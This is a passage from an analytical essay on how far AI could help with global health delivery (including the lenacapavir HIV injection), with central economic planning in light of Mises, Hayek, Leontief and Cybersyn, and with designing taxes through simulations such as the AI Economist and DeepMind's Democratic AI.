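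A different method gives a number of similar size. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, divided US spending on each major disease by the estimated cost of saving a life. They concluded that American aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year. Much of that aid has continued, so the loss should be well below this figure. But even a tenth of it would be 330,000 deaths a year from diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, because donors stopped paying for the work.

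### An HIV injection that makes delivery easier

Discovery still matters once an effective treatment exists, because a better one may be much easier to deliver. HIV is the clearest recent example. About 41 million people were living with the virus in 2025 and 570,000 died of related causes, according to World Health Organization figures in ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026).

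Since 2012, people at risk of HIV have had a pill that prevents infection. It works very well for those who take it every day, but many don't. Some forget, some can't get to a clinic for more, and some fear that a partner or parent will find the bottle. Gilead Sciences has since developed lenacapavir, an injection that protects for six months.

Gilead tested the injection against the standard pill. In the first large trial, among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who had the injection caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 given the pill. Blood tests showed that most of the women given pills weren't taking them regularly. In a second trial, mostly among men who have sex with men, 2 of the 2,179 people who had the injection caught HIV. allAfrica's *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir Strengthens Promise of HIV Prevention* (2026) reports that later data from both trials still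 showed almost no new infections and no new safety problems.

The daily HIV prevention pill had, in a sense, already solved the medical problem, but habit, privacy and distance still made it hard for people to take. Lenacapavir helped with these problems, which don't look like ones a scientist can do much about. It is injected twice a year, so people can protect themselves without becoming more disciplined.

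Lenacapavir costs about $28,000 a year in the United States, according to Nova News. At that price, protecting 20 million people would cost $560 billion a year, more than twice what rich countries gave in all official aid in 2024. Bargaining lowered the price for poorer countries, where a generic version will cost $40 a year. Protecting the same 20 million people would then cost $800 million a year, not counting staff and clinics.

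The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), which helps poor countries buy medicines, explains how this happened in its *Flash Market Update* (2026). In 2024 Gilead allowed six other manufacturers to make the drug without paying royalties. The health agency Unitaid and the Gates Foundation then supported agreements with two of them that fixed the price at $40. Charities also put up money early, when the risk was highest, and CIFF's *Lenacapavir* says this helped secure advance purchase agreements. An AGI might have designed these deals sooner, but Gilead would still have had to agree to give up sales, and somebody would still have had to put money at risk.

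The rollout has been quick by the standards of global health, but it is still small. Zambia and Eswatini began offering the injection in late 2025, within six months of its approval in the United States. By the end of April 2026, a little over 11,000 people in eight countries had started on it, while donors planned to reach more than 600,000 during the year. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia on November 25, and The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) says more were due in Uganda within days. CHAI had not expected generic doses until early 2027.

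Lenacapavir, a long-acting drug that prevents HIV, is almost perfectly effective, but shortages of money and doses still limit its use. The Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026) reports that the fund and the US government have raised their joint target from 2 million people to 3 million by 2028. CHAI puts the need at about 20 million a year. Demand far exceeds supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026), and the licences for the generic version do not cover every country. AVAC (2026), which campaigns for HIV prevention, quotes the view that the drug has to reach more than five million people a year to make a real difference.

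Still, the US government increased its commitment to lenacapavir in April 2026, a year after it had cut so much other health aid. One case doesn't prove much, and the decision may have had other causes. But a politician can more easily defend spending $40 on six-monthly injections that almost always work than on pills that many people don't take. allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026) notes that the generic injection should cost about as much as the pills, so donors get far more protection for the same money. In this way, a new discovery can reduce a political obstacle without anybody changing their values.

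This is probably the best argument for expecting AI to help with delivery. Drug designers can give an AI system the same aim, although nobody presents lenacapavir as an AI discovery. GB-0895, the asthma drug in late trials, is also injected only every six months, and its maker says it used AI to make the antibody last longer in the body. Other researchers are testing a measles vaccine on a small skin patch, which did well in an early trial in The Gambia. A volunteer with little training could apply it, and it should need less refrigeration than the usual vaccine. If it works, it could protect many of the children nurses don't reach today. It would do much less for the children in West Texas, whose parents could already get the vaccine but didn't want it.

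## Planning an economy: whether enough computation could replace markets

A clinic that offers the new HIV injection also needs syringes, electricity, fuel for its vans and parts to repair them. In most countries, firms rather than a central planner decide how much of each to make, largely by looking at prices. This leads to gluts, shortages and slumps, and goods go to people who can pay rather than to those who need them most. A sufficiently intelligent planner might do better.

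Economists have argued for more than a century about whether planning could replace markets, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. Socialists wanted a public authority to own the factories, mines and railways and run them according to a common plan. Their critics doubted that anyone could work out such a plan, so the debate is partly about what intelligence can do.

### Choosing a railway route without prices

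The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that rational planning is impossible without a market. His main example is a new railway. Suppose one route needs a tunnel, which takes a lot of labour, and another needs a bridge, which takes a lot of steel. A private company adds up the costs in money and picks the cheaper route. The price of steel reflects what other firms would pay for it, so the total is a rough measure of what the rest of the economy gives up. But if the state owns all the steel and never buys or sells it, steel has no price. The planners may know that people want a railway, but they can't tell which route would take less from the rest of the economy.

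Some socialists proposed to measure costs in hours of work. Mises objected with an example of two products that each take ten hours. The first takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, and each unit takes an hour to extract. The second takes nine hours of work and one unit of the material. They are equal when measured in hours, but the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. He also saw no way to say how many hours of simple work equal an hour of skilled work, except by looking at what people will pay for the results. Mises made an exception for an economy in which nothing changes, since it could repeat what had worked.

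The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices without a real market. Econlib, an online economics library, dates this proposal for "market socialism" to 1936 and 1937. The government would own the major industries, and a central board would set their prices. Managers would have to use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand production until making one more unit cost as much as it sold for.

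The board would then adjust prices by trial and error. If factories want 120 tonnes of copper at a price of $10 but the mines offer only 100, the board raises the price. If factories want 105 tonnes at $12 and the mines offer 110, it lowers the price a little. It keeps adjusting prices until supply matches demand for copper and every other good.

Thirty years later, Lange thought even this was unnecessary, because a computer could solve all the equations in less than a second. He compared the market to an old, slow computer, and said it also makes some people richer and others poorer before it reaches the right prices. But he granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to use actual shops to test their forecasts of what consumers want.

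### What a computer can work out

Lange was largely right about the equations. The economist Wassily Leontief developed a method for calculating how much each industry has to produce, given that industries use one another's products.

Suppose an economy makes only energy and steel. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of energy and 0.4 units of steel. Making one unit of steel uses up 0.3 units of energy and 0.1 units of steel. Households want 60 units of energy and 30 of steel. Producing only that much would leave them short, because production uses up 21 units of energy and 27 of steel. Replacing those units uses up another 12.3 units of energy and 11.1 of steel, which must also be replaced, and so on. The additions get smaller, and the total output needed approaches 105 units of energy and 80 of steel.

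Leontief's equation gives the same answer directly:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *x* is the total output of each industry, *A* is the table of inputs that each product needs, and *d* is what households want. In the example, *A* = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and *d* = (60, 30). The solution is *x* = (105, 80), which is easy to check:

- **Energy:** 0.2 × 105 + 0.3 × 80 + 60 = 105
- **Steel:** 0.4 × 105 + 0.1 × 80 + 30 = 80

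A real economy has far more products. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, use an estimate of ten million for the Soviet Union. They worked out how long a supercomputer from the mid-1980s, running 200 million instructions a second, would take to solve the equation:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole table exactly | About 1.5 million years |
| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds | About 3 years |
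| Approximate it in 20 rounds and skip the empty entries | About 17 minutes |

Skipping the empty entries saves much time because most products need few direct inputs. Bread, for example, needs flour and yeast but no tractor tyres. If each of the ten million products has 100 direct inputs, 20 rounds take 20 billion steps. At ten instructions per step, the old supercomputer would take 1,000 seconds. A modern laptop is hundreds of times faster, so it could finish in seconds if it had enough memory.

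Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 consumer goods was trivial on ordinary hardware, even though input needs in the model varied with the scale of production.

Cottrell and Cockshott would use the same method to calculate how much labour goes into each product, and they think this also answers Mises. Planners could treat years of training as an input, like the wear on a machine, and so compare skilled with simple work. They accept that no single unit can measure environmental damage, which people might have to weigh in political debate. Mises had similarly conceded that money can't measure the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil.

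But the computer can only work with the table and the demands that people give it. Suppose the steelworks claims to need 0.4 units of energy per unit of steel instead of the true 0.3. The solution changes to about 118 units of energy and 86 of steel, which is 12% and 7% more than needed. A faster computer would give the same answer, because the error is in the table.

Someone also has to decide what the plan should achieve, and the same problem arises in designing taxes. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, an earlier paper by Cockshott, explicitly does not cover how planners set their targets.

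### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, agreed that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face a problem "purely one of logic", but he thought no planner could have them all, because they are scattered among millions of people.

Hayek was thinking of everyday facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. They can be as useful as a scientific discovery, but only a few people know them, and they may be out of date by tomorrow. National statistics leave most of them out, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in quality and location.

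People can't always put what they know into words, either. Gogoll (2026) stresses this part of Hayek's argument in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, a study of software companies. A mechanic may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell, so they couldn't send that knowledge to a planning office even if it asked.

Hayek's solution was to let people on the spot decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. Suppose a tin mine closes or somebody discovers a new use for tin. Either way, the price of tin rises. A food company on another continent doesn't know why, but it now has a reason to use less tin. It may switch to another material, whose price then rises a little too. Tens of thousands of people adjust without being ordered to, and each decides with local knowledge that a planner lacks, such as whether a particular canning machine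 can handle aluminium.

Hayek did not think that markets do this perfectly. Prices also reflect how much money people have, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's need. Cottrell and Cockshott ask whether luxury cars are a better use of resources than simple housing just because the cars are more profitable. Hayek's argument gives no reason to think so, because it explains how markets use scattered knowledge and does not address whether they serve the right ends.

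Hayek was willing to believe that a group of experts could command the best scientific knowledge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a prediction of a protein's shape is knowledge of that sort, so an AI system's success in producing it would be weak evidence that the system could run an economy.

### Why a factory manager might lie

Even if people could put everything they know into words, they might not want to share it. Private information is what a person or firm knows about its own wants, costs or means and may have reason to misreport.

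A hypothetical state tractor factory can make 100 tractors in a good month, and about half of all months are good. It can make 80 in almost any month. The planning ministry asks the manager for the factory's capacity, makes that number her target and pays her a bonus whenever she meets it. She gets the bonus about half the time if she says 100 and nearly always if she says 80. She also has a reason to stop at 80 in a good month, because a record of 100 could lead the ministry to raise her target. Soviet managers faced much the same incentives.

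If all her colleagues do the same, the ministry plans for 20% fewer tractors than the country could make. An intelligent planner might compare similar factories, but that helps little if they all understate their capacity in the same way. Private companies have this problem too, since their managers also like easy targets. Competition helps somewhat, because a company that makes too little can lose customers to a rival.

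Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Suppose two factories want the same machine, which is worth $100,000 to one and $70,000 to the other. If the planner gives it to whichever reports the higher value, both will exaggerate. If the winner must also pay what the loser said the machine was worth, neither gains by exaggerating. The first factory pays $70,000 however much it exaggerates, and the second can win only by paying $100,000 for a machine worth $70,000 to it.

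The economist Theodore Groves generalised this idea to many kinds of decision. The payments make each participant bear the effect of its report on everyone else. They work only if factories care about the money, which is doubtful if the state covers their losses. Factories can also collude. The second factory could agree to report that the machine is worth nothing to it, in return for a share of what the first saves.

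There are also limits that no designer can overcome. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved an impossibility theorem about the simplest possible trade, between one seller who owns an item and one buyer who might want it. They assumed that:

- Only the seller knows what the item is worth to the seller, and only the buyer knows what it is worth to the buyer.
- The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade makes sense.
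- Both care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these assumptions, no rules can make the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money or somebody expects to lose by taking part. The theorem covers all possible rules, including any that a superintelligence might invent.

Suppose, for example, that the item is worth $80 to the buyer and $50 to the seller. Neither can gain by lying if the buyer pays the $50 that the seller reported and the seller receives the $80 that the buyer reported, but somebody has to supply the missing $30. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best rules without a subsidy allow a trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. That wastes about 16% of the possible gains from trade.

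The theorem applies to both markets and planning, so it isn't an argument for markets over planning. The loss shrinks quickly when many people trade similar items. A government can also pay a subsidy, force people to take part, or try to find out the truth for itself. If AI made inspection cheap enough, much private information would stop being private.

### Chile's experiment with Cybersyn

From 1971 to 1973, Chile tried to manage part of its economy with the help of a computer. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many large firms and needed a way to run them. It hired Stafford Beer, a British expert on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Beer and a Chilean team designed Project Cybersyn.

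They linked factories to the capital, Santiago, by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Factories reported figures such as output, stocks and absent workers. Software on a mainframe computer compared each figure with its recent pattern and flagged unusual changes. The factory had some time to fix the problem before an alert went to the next level of management. The team also worked on a simulator of the economy and built a prototype control room, which never came into regular use.

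Cybersyn was meant to alert managers to problems, and it left many decisions to the people in the factories, as Hayek would have advised. It never calculated a plan for the whole economy, although Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* connects it with Lange's idea of letting a computer replace the market.

The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and threatened supplies of food and fuel. Officials used it to learn where there were shortages and which roads were open, and to direct the roughly 200 trucks the government still had. These quick messages, rather than the software, helped the government survive the strike.

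The armed forces overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973, and the new regime soon abandoned Cybersyn. The project ended for political reasons, before anyone could find out how well it would have worked. Even a finished version would have done little about Chile's high inflation or the conflict over who should own its industries.

### A simulated planner that beat a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares a planner with a market in artificial economies of 150 industries. The planner solves Leontief's equation using demand estimates that are off by about 3%. In the market, 140 firms produce more when they expect a higher profit, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. A separate program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and corruption.

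The planner's mean loss was 0.10 in the ten main economies, compared with 0.31 for the market. The planner also did better than the market in five further economies and in all 100 that Fernández Salguero later added. A search that included corruption and attacks on transport found no conditions under which the planner did worse.

Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 industries had no firms, because the program assigned firms to industries at random. No new firm could enter, however large the shortage. In a real market, such shortages would probably attract new firms.

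The planner had other advantages. It had the true table of inputs, every industry's capacity and much of the local information that Hayek thought nobody could collect. The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. It also made the planner cover at least 94% of demand for essential goods where capacity allowed, and counted unmet essential demand as one of the losses in its scoring.

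In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the market left 78%. Fernández Salguero attributes the difference to the planner's rule of putting essential goods first, not to planning itself. A country with markets can also prioritize essential goods, for example by keeping public reserves of fuel.

A separate test examined whether people would gain by exaggerating their needs. An audit caught 91% of the exaggerations, and the penalties made lying unprofitable. But the auditor started with independent, nearly accurate figures that nobody could tamper with. A government with such good figures would hardly need to ask people what they needed. The simulation also did not include firms that hide their capacity, so it does not resolve the tractor factory problem.

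### Could sensors and AI agents replace prices?

Hayek wrote before computers could keep track of individual goods. Today a large retailer can track every box of screws, and a sensor can signal at once that a machine is idle. Planners no longer have to lump different goods together to make the numbers manageable. AI can even learn some things that people can't put into words. For example, a program trained on recordings of failing pumps might learn to detect faults that a mechanic recognizes by ear. Hayek's claim that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" is much less convincing than it was in 1945.

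Amodei reports a version of this argument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Companies such as Walmart and Uber may have begun to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could, so economists might have to revise Hayek's view of who has the best local knowledge.

These companies show that planning can work on an enormous scale, but they plan with the help of prices. Uber learns how badly people want a ride partly by raising the fare, and Walmart compares what different suppliers charge. Customers can also go elsewhere if either company misjudges them. Mises made a similar point in 1920 about state-owned firms, which he thought could calculate sensibly because the economy around them still had markets.

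Sensors also record what people do, not what they would do if they had other choices. A scanner can show that a family bought rice, but not how much it would give up for a larger flat or whether it would like a product that nobody has invented. Someone has to create this information by offering the flat or the product. In a market, firms do this all the time by risking their money on new ideas, most of which customers reject.

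Cottrell and Cockshott think a planned economy could experiment too. It could set aside part of its labour for new ideas and let inventors apply to more than one agency. That seems workable, since governments already fund research in a similar way. But committees can be slow to see the value of an unusual idea, as the inventor of the mRNA technology found. An AI system might judge such ideas better, though it would still have to wait to see what people did with them.

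Sensors would also be of limited use in the tractor factory, because they might show that it makes 80 tractors a month but not that it could make 100. A planner could estimate the true capacity from the speed of the machines, but the manager could slow them down once she knew this.

AI agents might gather much of the missing information. In Samothrakis's scheme, every person reports their needs daily and every factory reports the inputs it needs. Few people would want to do that for long, but an agent that knew them well could do it for them. However, an agent loyal to a factory manager would understate her factory's capacity, perhaps more cleverly than she could. If it were loyal to the planner, she would have good reason to hide things from it. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem all had the same goal, but agents for different factories and households would not.

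Loyal agents could still bargain with one another, even thousands of times a day, until they agreed on who should get what and on what terms. Those terms would be prices, so AI would have made the market faster and more detailed instead of replacing it. Poor people might benefit from having a skilled negotiator, but they would still have little to bargain with.

Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve the calculation problem. He suspects an economy is a bit like a chaotic system, too complex for anyone to manage except in a mostly decentralised way. This is a weaker objection than Hayek's. A planner who corrects the plan every night, as Samothrakis proposes, doesn't need to know how much bread people will want next year. Long-range forecasts matter more for a power station, which may take ten years to build, but private investors have to forecast demand too.

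A better reason for doubt is that AI would also change the economy that the planner has to understand. If every firm had brilliant AI systems, they would probably invent new products and methods much faster. A superintelligent planner might run the economy of 2026 quite well but struggle to keep up with an economy full of other superintelligent systems. Amodei adds that governments shouldn't hand over economic policy to an AI system even if it could do the job.

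Planning only part of the economy is more promising. Samothrakis wants to provide necessities such as food, housing and electricity directly and leave the rest to the market. People's basic needs are fairly similar and change slowly, so a computer could forecast them reasonably well from past consumption. Hayek's argument has less force here than for fashion or new technology. But Samothrakis assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating, and a factory that supplied the programme could have the same reasons to hide its capacity as the tractor factory.

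## Taxes and redistribution: letting a machine design the rules

A government that wants everyone to have food and housing can leave their production to markets and use taxes to move money from richer people to poorer ones. But taxes also affect how much people work. If a surgeon keeps only half of what she earns from an extra operation, she may go home instead, which leaves less money to share.

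In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best compromise:

*τ* = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*)

Here *τ* is the tax rate on each extra dollar at a given income. *G* is how much society values an extra dollar for people who earn more than that income, compared with one for the average person. *α* is larger when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the tax. If *e* is 0.5, people who can keep 10% more of each extra dollar earn about 5% more.

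If *G* is 0.2 and *α* is 2, the best tax rate is 62% when the elasticity is 0.25 and 29% when it is 1. So a government that uses the formula has to know how people will respond to the tax and decide how much a rich person's dollar matters. Researchers have tried to use AI for both tasks.

### A tax-setter that learns in a simulated economy

Saez assumed that people decide independently how much to work. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) studies an economy in which people also trade with one another, using a computer game with four simulated workers. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns 11.3 coins for the least skilled worker and 22.2 for the most skilled. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to earn coins with as little effort as possible. Without being told to specialise, the less skilled workers learned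 to gather materials and sell them to the best builder.

Another neural network, the planner, sets the taxes. It receives data on what the workers earn and trade but not on how skilled they are. A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the game divides the revenue equally among the workers.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. If the planner tries very high taxes before the workers have learned to earn a living, the workers may learn that work never pays. So Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes, then introduced taxes capped at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100%.

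The planner's goal was to make equality times productivity as large as possible. Productivity is the total number of coins that the workers own. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*| / (2*N* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>*)

equality = 1 − Gini × *N* / (*N* − 1)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of coins that worker *i* owns and *N* is the number of workers. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. For two workers, it is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between them to their total. If one has 75 coins and the other has 25, the gap is 50 and the total is 100, so equality is 1 − 50/100 = 0.5.

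Measured by equality times productivity, the AI-designed tax scored 16% higher than the Saez formula and about 31% higher than no tax at all. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. It achieved these results even though the workers learned to avoid some of the tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next.

The advantage shrank when Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a revised version of the work, gave the Saez formula whichever elasticity worked best. The AI tax then beat it by 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. They also tried a much simpler economy that meets Saez's assumptions, and there the planner arrived at practically the same taxes as the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also reports this result.

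This suggests that the method is sound and that its advantage in the larger game comes from effects that the formula leaves out. For example, when the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone. The poorest workers then earned less, although their incomes were far too low to be taxed at that rate.

Zheng and colleagues also paid Americans to play a version of the game without trading, under a simpler AI-designed tax with fixed rates. This tax did better than the Saez tax on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players, but only about as well on equality times productivity, so the test gives no evidence that the 16% gain would carry over to people. The human players also behaved differently from the simulated ones, for instance by often blocking one another's way to the wood and stone.

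*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) doesn't recommend its tax for a real economy. It points out that the rates were above 50% at all income levels and as high as 80% for people with lower incomes, which few governments would consider.

Later projects have used language models to set the taxes, with mixed results. In the simulation of *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model's tax raised social welfare by 93% compared with the US tax system, but a schedule derived from Saez's formula raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language model beat the Saez tax. Each project used its own simulated economy, so neither result is much evidence about which tax would work better in a real one. Research continues, for example in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), but Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as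 still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

### How the objective decides the answer

The planner pursued equality times productivity because Zheng and colleagues chose that as its objective function, the quantity that an optimising system has to make as large or as small as possible. A different choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a government can choose between two policies in an economy of two people:

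| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Output | 100 | 75 |
| Equality × output | 50 | 52.5 |
| Richer person's income | 75 | 48.75 |
| Poorer person's income | 25 | 26.25 |

Policy B scores higher on equality times output, but policy A produces more. The richer person's income is 26.25 lower under policy B, while the poorer person's is only 1.25 higher. The other 25 is lost because people produce less. Some people would call this a terrible bargain, but others would accept it because they think a wide gap between rich and poor is harmful in itself.

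Multiplying the two numbers is also a choice. If we give equality slightly less weight by raising it to the power of 0.8 before multiplying, policy A scores higher, by 57.4 to 56.4. A computer can find the best policy for any of these measures, but it can't calculate which measure to use, because ranking them would require another measure that somebody would have to choose.

The same thing happened in the AI Economist's simulations. The Saez tax always beat the US federal tax on a measure that gives extra weight to the poor, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. On productivity alone, having no taxes beat every tax, including the one the AI designed.

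Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues more generally that it is circular to hope AI will find "apolitical" solutions to political problems, because AI can only optimise after people have agreed on what to optimise, and reaching that agreement is the political problem.

Rehak grants that some tasks need little negotiation. If a factory uses AI to predict when a machine will break down, hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method. In a school, people may agree that pupils should learn more but disagree about whether software should record their behaviour to help them do so. When someone proposes to use AI to make "better" political decisions, even the goal is unclear.

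This is a good argument against anyone who presents the output of a tax planner as neutral. But Rehak goes too far in writing that AI systems "cannot help to solve" such political questions. People often choose an objective without knowing what it implies. Someone who likes the sound of equality times output might change their mind after learning that this objective can mean taking 26 coins from one person to give one to another. An AI system that worked out such consequences for real policies would better inform the political debate, although people would still have to choose.

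### Letting voters supply the objective

Another reply to Rehak is that a machine could learn the objective from votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with a four-player investment game (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, though in some games all four receive 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so each player earns more by keeping their coins. This is a collective-action problem, and contributions did fall from round to round.

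Koster and colleagues compared equal division with two other rules. The first pays players in proportion to the number of coins they contribute. The second pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich player who gives half.

Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of their 2 coins. The 11 coins grow to 17.6, and the rules divide them as follows:

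| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Paying players by the number of coins they contribute rewards investment but keeps the rich player far ahead. Paying by share benefits the poor players, but the rich player gets back only half of the 5 coins and so has little reason to contribute. In the experiments, poor players under this rule learned to contribute more, while the rich player did not.

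The researchers then had an AI system look for a more popular rule:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records of earlier games.
2. These virtual players voted between rules. They tended to choose the one that paid them more relative to the coins they had started with, which was also the best predictor of how people voted.
3. The AI system tried out rules on the virtual players and adjusted them to win more votes.
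4. New people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted in a final set of paid rounds. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

The AI system found a rule that pays players mostly according to the share of their own coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The rule combines help for people who start with less, an idea common on the left, with strictness towards people who don't contribute, which is more common on the right.

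Most players preferred it to every rival:

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| By coins contributed | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| By share of own coins contributed | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| A rule that AI designed for perfectly rational players | 421 of 736 (57.2%) |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 players |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They reacted too little to how much the players contributed, and in particular gave too little to poor players who had been generous.

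When players started with unequal amounts, the rule for rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, whose votes would have been enough for a majority. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and the rule did not win the poorer players' votes.

In the most unequal games, where the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2, the AI's rule won 47.4% of votes against payment by share, which is too close to an even split to show which rule players preferred.

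The experiment answers the charge of circularity fairly well, because nobody had to define fairness for the AI system and it found a rule that people liked better than the standard ones. But the researchers made several political choices. They gave everyone one vote, let the majority decide, and recruited the voters online in Britain and the United States. In a game with three rich players and one poor one, the same method might well learn to neglect the poor player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities, but somebody has to choose them. Majority voting can also produce paradoxes when there are more than two options.

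Real voters also differ from the players. The players received their coins at random, whereas many people believe they earned their income and object more strongly when someone redistributes it. The players voted after ten rounds under each rule, but citizens rarely live under two tax systems before choosing one. Koster and colleagues reject the idea of "AI government" and want elected people to decide which policies to adopt.

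### Predicting what taxpayers will do

Even after voters agree on an objective, a government has to predict how people will respond to a new tax. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI is on course to make such predictions better than people do (*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025, revised May 2026). The obstacle is what economists call an identification problem, a gap in knowledge that more data of the same kind cannot close.

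Opinion polls have this problem. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people in the sample responded. If none of the others supported him, his true support was 0.7%. If all of them did, it was 99.4%. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same views as similar people who do.

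With taxes, the missing facts are ones that nobody could ever collect, because we can't observe what the same person would have done under a different tax. Suppose 20% of a country's taxpayers live in regions with a high tax, and 70% of them work full time. The government wants to know how many people would work full time if the whole country had the high tax. The high-tax regions account for 14% of all taxpayers (70% of 20%). The other 80% of taxpayers might all work full time under the high tax, or none of them might. The answer therefore depends on what the government assumes about them:

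| Assumption about the other taxpayers | Share of all taxpayers who would work full time |
|---|---|
| None | 14% to 94% |
| Their rate of full-time work would be within 10 percentage points of 70% | 62% to 78% |
| Their rate would be exactly 70% | 70% |

Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The last assumption gives the most useful answer but is the hardest to believe. These regions may have chosen a high tax because their residents don't mind paying it, and people who did mind may have moved away. A superintelligence could calculate the ranges instantly, but they would be just as wide.

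Tacchetti and colleagues note that the best tax rate can be anywhere from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the assumed elasticity, which measures how strongly people respond to taxes. Even in the AI Economist's simulated world, where the researchers could record everything, the usual statistical method gave an elasticity of about 0.87, while the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues found this value by rerunning the simulation with many different ones, which a government cannot do with a real economy.

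Simulated taxpayers can't simply replace the missing observations, either. Their reactions depend on the goals researchers gave them or the past behaviour they learned to imitate. If those are a poor guide to how real taxpayers would react, a faster computer won't correct the predictions.

A government could accept the uncertainty and look for a tax that does reasonably well in any case. Suppose it expects the following levels of welfare:

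| | People respond weakly | People respond strongly |
|---|---|---|
| High tax | 90 | 40 |
| Low tax | 50 | 50 |

If the government wants the worst possible result to be as good as it can be, it should choose the low tax, which guarantees 50. If it wants to limit how far its result could fall short of the best choice, it should choose the high tax, which can fall short by at most 10, compared with 40 for the low tax. Dominitz and Manski find the second method attractive but stress that experts have not agreed on one. Calculation can't settle which method to use, so people have to make that judgment here, too.

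Dominitz and Manski also make a more debatable claim, that current kinds of AI will not be better than humans at finding credible assumptions. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning research usually fills gaps by assuming that the missing data resemble the observed data. This is a reasonable criticism of those methods, but it is weak evidence of how well a leading AI system could reason about a particular tax. A system that knew the details of every past tax reform might notice a useful comparison that economists had missed, or find records that contain some of the missing facts. Dominitz and Manski accept that different kinds of data can help, and that AI might one day develop a better approach that humans can't yet imagine.

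### Could a machine run the missing experiments?

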